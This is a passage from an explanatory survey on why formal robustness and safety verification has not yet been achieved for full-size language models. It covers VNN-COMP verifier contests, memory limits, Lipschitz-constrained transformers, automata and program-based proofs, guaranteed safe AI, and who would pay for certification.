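Most certificates for chat models treat the model as a black box and rely on noise, voting or a filter placed around it, so a larger model only increases the computation each query needs. Verifiers such as CROWN and its successors use the weights to prove properties of an image classifier itself, but nobody has yet done this for a full-size language model. The obstacles are the size of the models, the looseness of the bounds, the number of possible texts and the difficulty of defining a safe reply. It is also unclear who would pay for a proof.

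### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual verification contest, VNN-COMP, is the best measure of what verifiers can do. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on rented computers. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the 2025 contest, one of which withdrew, and that it had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of tasks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 24 regular sets and 6 extended sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier α,β-CROWN won both contests. The table lists some of the networks in the 2026 contest.

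| Task set | What the network does | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies a sentence from its embedding | about 4,000 | 30 |
| ViT | Classifies CIFAR-10 images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Draws a road scene and estimates the distance to a vehicle in it | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
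| VGG-16 | Classifies ImageNet pictures | 138 million | about 150,000 |

VGG-16 first appeared in the contest in 2022 and is still the largest network whose size the organisers list. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is 58 times as large. Some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, which is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger ViT network.

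Parameter counts alone can make verifiers look more capable than they are. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers, so a verifier can halve each input range and check 32 smaller boxes. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 cGAN tasks. A 20-token prompt to GPT-2 small becomes 15,360 input numbers, and halving each range would produce 2¹⁵³⁶⁰ boxes.

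The ViT networks are simpler than ordinary transformers. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 1/255.

Even a moderate increase in size can make verification harder. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed another 2026 task set, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing changes of up to 2/255. Verification timed out on 6.6% of the images for a seven-layer network trained for certification, and on 14.3% for a wider version of the same network. The wider network was more accurate on clean images (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but its certified accuracy was lower (60.3% compared with 66.0%). Width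 made almost no difference when changes of up to 8/255 were allowed, so the effect depends on the training and the threat model as well as the size.

Verifiers have improved quickly, which is the best reply to the size obstacle. One long-standing task set covers 45 small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Its 186 tasks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per task. Across the regular sets, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks. However, many of these were easy. A deliberately simple tool that combined a gradient attack with CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, settled 46% of them.

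Software development may also become less of a bottleneck. A team at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. Faster programming makes new methods quicker to try, but exact verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

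It also makes independent checking more important, because a bug in a verifier can produce a false proof. The contest organisers can detect a false proof only when someone finds a valid counterexample or they already know the right answer. Some task sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof in a form that another program can check.

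### What fills the memory

CROWN bounds each neuron by a linear function of the neurons in earlier layers, so it has to store a coefficient for every pair. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons per token in the feed-forward part of each layer, or 61,440 for a 20-token prompt. A full table of coefficients between two such layers has 3.8 billion entries and takes 15 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. For a 1,000-token prompt, the table would take 38,000 gigabytes. A verifier can compute the table in pieces, but this requires many more passes through the network.

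The largest graphics processor available in the contest has 24 gigabytes of memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, so they would not fit even without the bounds that the verifier has to store.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relieve the shortage by dividing the work between two graphics processors. They adapted two methods that developers use to train large models.

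Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks the verifier also needs bounds on the neurons inside the split part, and computing them with CROWN would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead. This caused the shift of up to 792 in the bounds of the six-layer digit classifier described earlier, while the bounds of a two-layer classifier barely changed. A method that saves memory by using interval bounds would therefore be least useful for deep networks, which need the memory most.

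Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this loss. Each processor stores half of every weight matrix, and the program assembles one complete matrix at a time, just before using it. Sharding doesn't change the arithmetic, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

These savings disappeared in complete verification, where the weights take up very little of the memory. α-CROWN tunes a slope for each unstable neuron and keeps separate slopes for each property and each case that branch-and-bound creates. On a six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights raised peak memory on each processor from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes because of the extra communication. A two-layer transformer from the contest had 0.3 megabytes of weights but reached a peak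 of 1,020 megabytes.

A language model would make this worse because it has so many possible outputs. To prove that GPT-2 small keeps the same next token, a verifier must compare that token with 50,256 alternatives. If it uses a separate slope for each pairing of a hidden neuron with an alternative token, a 20-token prompt requires 37 billion slopes before any branching. These take up 148 gigabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for the model's weights. The verifier could save memory by processing the alternatives in groups, which would take longer, or by sharing slopes between them, which would loosen the bounds.

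Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who ran all their tests on two processors, suggest dividing the slopes between processors as the next step. More processors would provide more memory, but each extra split in branch-and-bound can still double the number of cases.

### Training a transformer to have tighter bounds

Certified training made interval bounds nearly exact for some image classifiers, so a similar method might work for transformers. One candidate is to limit the model's Lipschitz constant during training, as LipsLev does for convolutional text classifiers, and then divide the margin by that constant to get a certified radius.

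Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a developer has to change the architecture as well as the training. Newhouse and colleagues (2025) did both in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, limiting the size of every weight matrix throughout training. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% validation accuracy with a constant below 2. The results were much weaker at 145 million parameters. The model matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model on internet text only when the proven constant rose above 10²⁶⁰. With a much smaller constant, its accuracy was about 21%.

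A Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁰ gives a certified radius too small to be useful. A margin of 1 gives a radius of around 10⁻²⁶⁰, while the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit floating-point format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, because the proven constant combines worst cases across layers.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They argue that limiting sensitivity forces attention to spread its weight too evenly. They base this on earlier studies, not their own experiment, but the softmax formula shows why it could happen. To give one token 99% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, a head must score it about 11.5 higher than each of the others. Moving that 99% to another token means changing the difference between the two tokens' scores by about 23, and a head can do this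 in response to a slightly different query only if it is very sensitive to its input.

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a model's output can change relative to the distance between input vectors, but an attacker changes a text by whole tokens. If replacing one word moves its vector a long way, even a small constant gives only a weak guarantee.

Training could limit a model's sensitivity only near the inputs that a certificate has to cover, as certified training for image classifiers already does. Attention could then remain sharp elsewhere. But a model that must attend to different tokens after a one-word change would still need high sensitivity between the original and changed texts.

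### Too many texts to query

Some developers don't publish their models' weights, so an outside verifier could only submit texts and read the answers. To prove that a model behaves safely on every text of up to n tokens, the verifier must in the worst case try them all. If it skips one text, it cannot distinguish a model that fails only on that text from one that never fails, because both give the same answers to every other text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of queries grows as Vⁿ, which is about 10⁹⁴ for 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary.

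Randomised smoothing is consistent with this limit because it certifies a vote over noisy texts, not the original model. To certify the original model on so many texts, a verifier must use information about how the model computes its answers. Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that existing methods can analyse exactly.

A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states. Each token moves weight from one state to another, multiplying it by a number that depends on the token and the two states. The automaton's value for a text is the total weight over all paths through the states. Algorithms can test whether two automata compute the same function on texts of every length, without listing the texts.

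The construction covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and has two steps. The first rewrites attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. Suppose the first token has value 4 and an unnormalised attention weight of 1, and the second has value 2 and a weight of 3. After the first token, the running average is 4 and the total weight is 1. The second token raises the total to 4 and contributes three quarters of the new average, giving

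**¾ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 2.5,**

which is exactly what attention computes. The printed construction then divides by the total weight once more, which would give 0.625. Leaving out that last division makes it correct.

The running calculation also needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. In a one-layer model without position information, that query depends only on which token comes last, so a program could run one copy of the calculation for each token in the vocabulary. This fails in a deeper model because the query depends on the whole text.

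The second step derives the automaton from the model's outputs. The program makes a table with a row for each possible beginning and a column for each possible ending, both up to θ tokens long. Each cell holds the model's output on that beginning followed by that ending. If the infinite table, with no length limit, has rank d, an automaton with d states computes the same function exactly. In practice, the program uses a low-rank approximation of the finite table.

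For an alphabet of two letters and θ = 2, the table has 49 cells. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and the same θ, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁸ cells. Filling it means running the model on every text of up to four tokens, which would take about 200,000 years at a million texts per second. The method therefore still needs the exhaustive search it was meant to avoid. Using only a sample of beginnings and endings would reduce the work, but the automaton could then be wrong about texts outside the sample.

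Agarwal and colleagues also present a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs have nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. The test needs only samples, so it could apply to a commercial model. Suppose it establishes that the probabilities of all texts differ by at most 0.01 in total, and someone proves that the automaton never produces a harmful text. The probability that the language model produces a harmful text is then at most 0.5%. At a million replies a day, that still allows 5,000 harmful ones. The guarantee applies only to the distribution tested, and an attacker can choose prompts that are rare in it.

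### Verifying a program instead of a network

Another way to cover all texts is to write down what a transformer has learned as a short program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, a language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its programs mainly count how often something has happened earlier in a text. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a text contains more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even, which transformers also have trouble learning.

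A four-rule program can check whether square brackets match. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far and looks for any point where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The table shows its calculation for the text "[ ] ] [".

| Character | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
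| Accepted if the text ended here | no | yes | no | no |

The final counts are equal, but the program rejects the text because the third character closed a bracket that was never open.

A verifier can prove facts about such a program for texts of every length. For example, it can prove that every accepted text has an even number of characters. The two counts add up to one after the first character, and each further character adds one to exactly one of them, so by induction their total always equals the length. An accepted text has equal counts, so its length is twice one of them and must be even.

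Jiang and colleagues automate such proofs by translating C-RASP into Lustre, which is used for embedded control software and already has powerful verifiers. Their tool can check whether two programs accept the same texts, whether one accepts everything the other does, or whether a program accepts anything at all. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each test problem. No tool can succeed on every C-RASP program, because even checking whether a program accepts a trivial set of texts is undecidable, meaning no algorithm always gives the right answer.

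Jiang and colleagues learn the verified program from examples of accepted and rejected texts rather than translating it from a trained network. Their search makes random changes to the program and keeps most of those that help. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models. Even if a program and a chat model agree on every example tested, a proof about the program does not apply to the chat model until someone also proves that the two agree on all other texts.

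### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

Compact proofs keep the trained network and use an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

A verifier could run the model on all 16.8 million sequences of four numbers chosen from a list of 64. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. If the attention head always gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight, the model must correctly output the largest number. The verifier then has to check how closely the model's parameters follow this description, which requires comparing pairs of numbers instead of whole sequences.

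Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker accuracy bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the model made the bounds tighter. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to use a worst-case bound for this part at every step, and the errors accumulate, much as they do in interval bounds.

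These proofs are also weaker than a robustness certificate, because they only give a minimum share of inputs on which the model is right, and an attacker could still choose an input from the rest. Extending them to a chat model would require a precise explanation of nearly everything that affects its answer, and interpretability researchers don't have one for any full-size model.

### Saying what the model must not do

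All these methods need a mathematical statement of the property to prove. For "output the largest number" that is easy, but for "cause no serious harm" it requires a description of harm and of how the model's outputs lead to it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
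2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Small versions of this plan already exist for control systems. In one VNN-COMP task set, the property is that a controller brings a simulated two-dimensional drone back to a stable state. The proof uses a number that must keep falling as the drone moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In another set, which uses networks with up to about 4,000 parameters, the property is that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it. This must hold across the whole range of states, which have two to six dimensions. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 of these tasks, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

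The drone tasks also show the plan's main weakness. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore covers only the approximation, and if a gust of wind or a worn motor makes the real drone behave differently, the proof no longer applies to it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects to the wider use of formal verification to make AI safe. A proof is about symbols, so its practical value depends on how well they match the real world. He argues that the most serious dangers from AI involve systems too complex to model that accurately. To prove that a new molecule can't harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need a reliable model of the human body and detailed data about the people exposed to the molecule.

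Supporters of the plan can reply that engineers always reason from models, and that stating an assumption makes it easier to criticise. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm, and for world models that include uncertainty. This answers Dickson's objection for narrow systems that engineers can already model well, such as an aircraft controller. It doesn't help much with a chat model that anyone can ask about anything, because a limit on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

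Some properties of software can be proved with almost no model of the physical world. If an AI system writes a program, a verifier can prove that the program never reads outside its allotted memory, because the rules of the programming language provide the model that the proof needs. The proof covers only the program, so the size of the AI system that wrote it doesn't matter. However, chat models mostly produce ordinary text, which has no such rules.

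The only language task set that the contest organisers describe, safeNLP, shows how much a specification for text can leave out. Its designers take a sentence, generate variants with altered characters, words or phrasing, and use a separate language model to convert them all into lists of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains those lists, and the verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

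### Who would pay for a proof

None of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest came from a company that develops leading language models. Nearly all came from university groups. The exceptions came from a French public research institute, which worked with a software company, and from a programmer with no affiliation. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. The organisers published their evaluation software partly because renting computers was expensive and they wanted teams to be able to test their tools elsewhere.

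Developers of chat models have little commercial reason to pursue certification. Certified training usually makes a model less accurate, which users notice immediately. A certificate covering a tiny change to a token's vector would be hard to explain to customers and would not stop an ordinary jailbreak. Developers' system cards for new models commonly report how often attacks succeeded in tests. These results are easier to obtain and cover the full-size model, but they give only an upper limit on its robustness.

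Regulation could require evidence about particular behaviours. safeNLP's designers cite EU legislation requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and argue that developers should give firm and, if possible, formal guarantees of accurate disclosure. One of their two classifiers recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", and a verifier can prove that it gives the same result for every point in a box around such a question. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot could still claim to be human.
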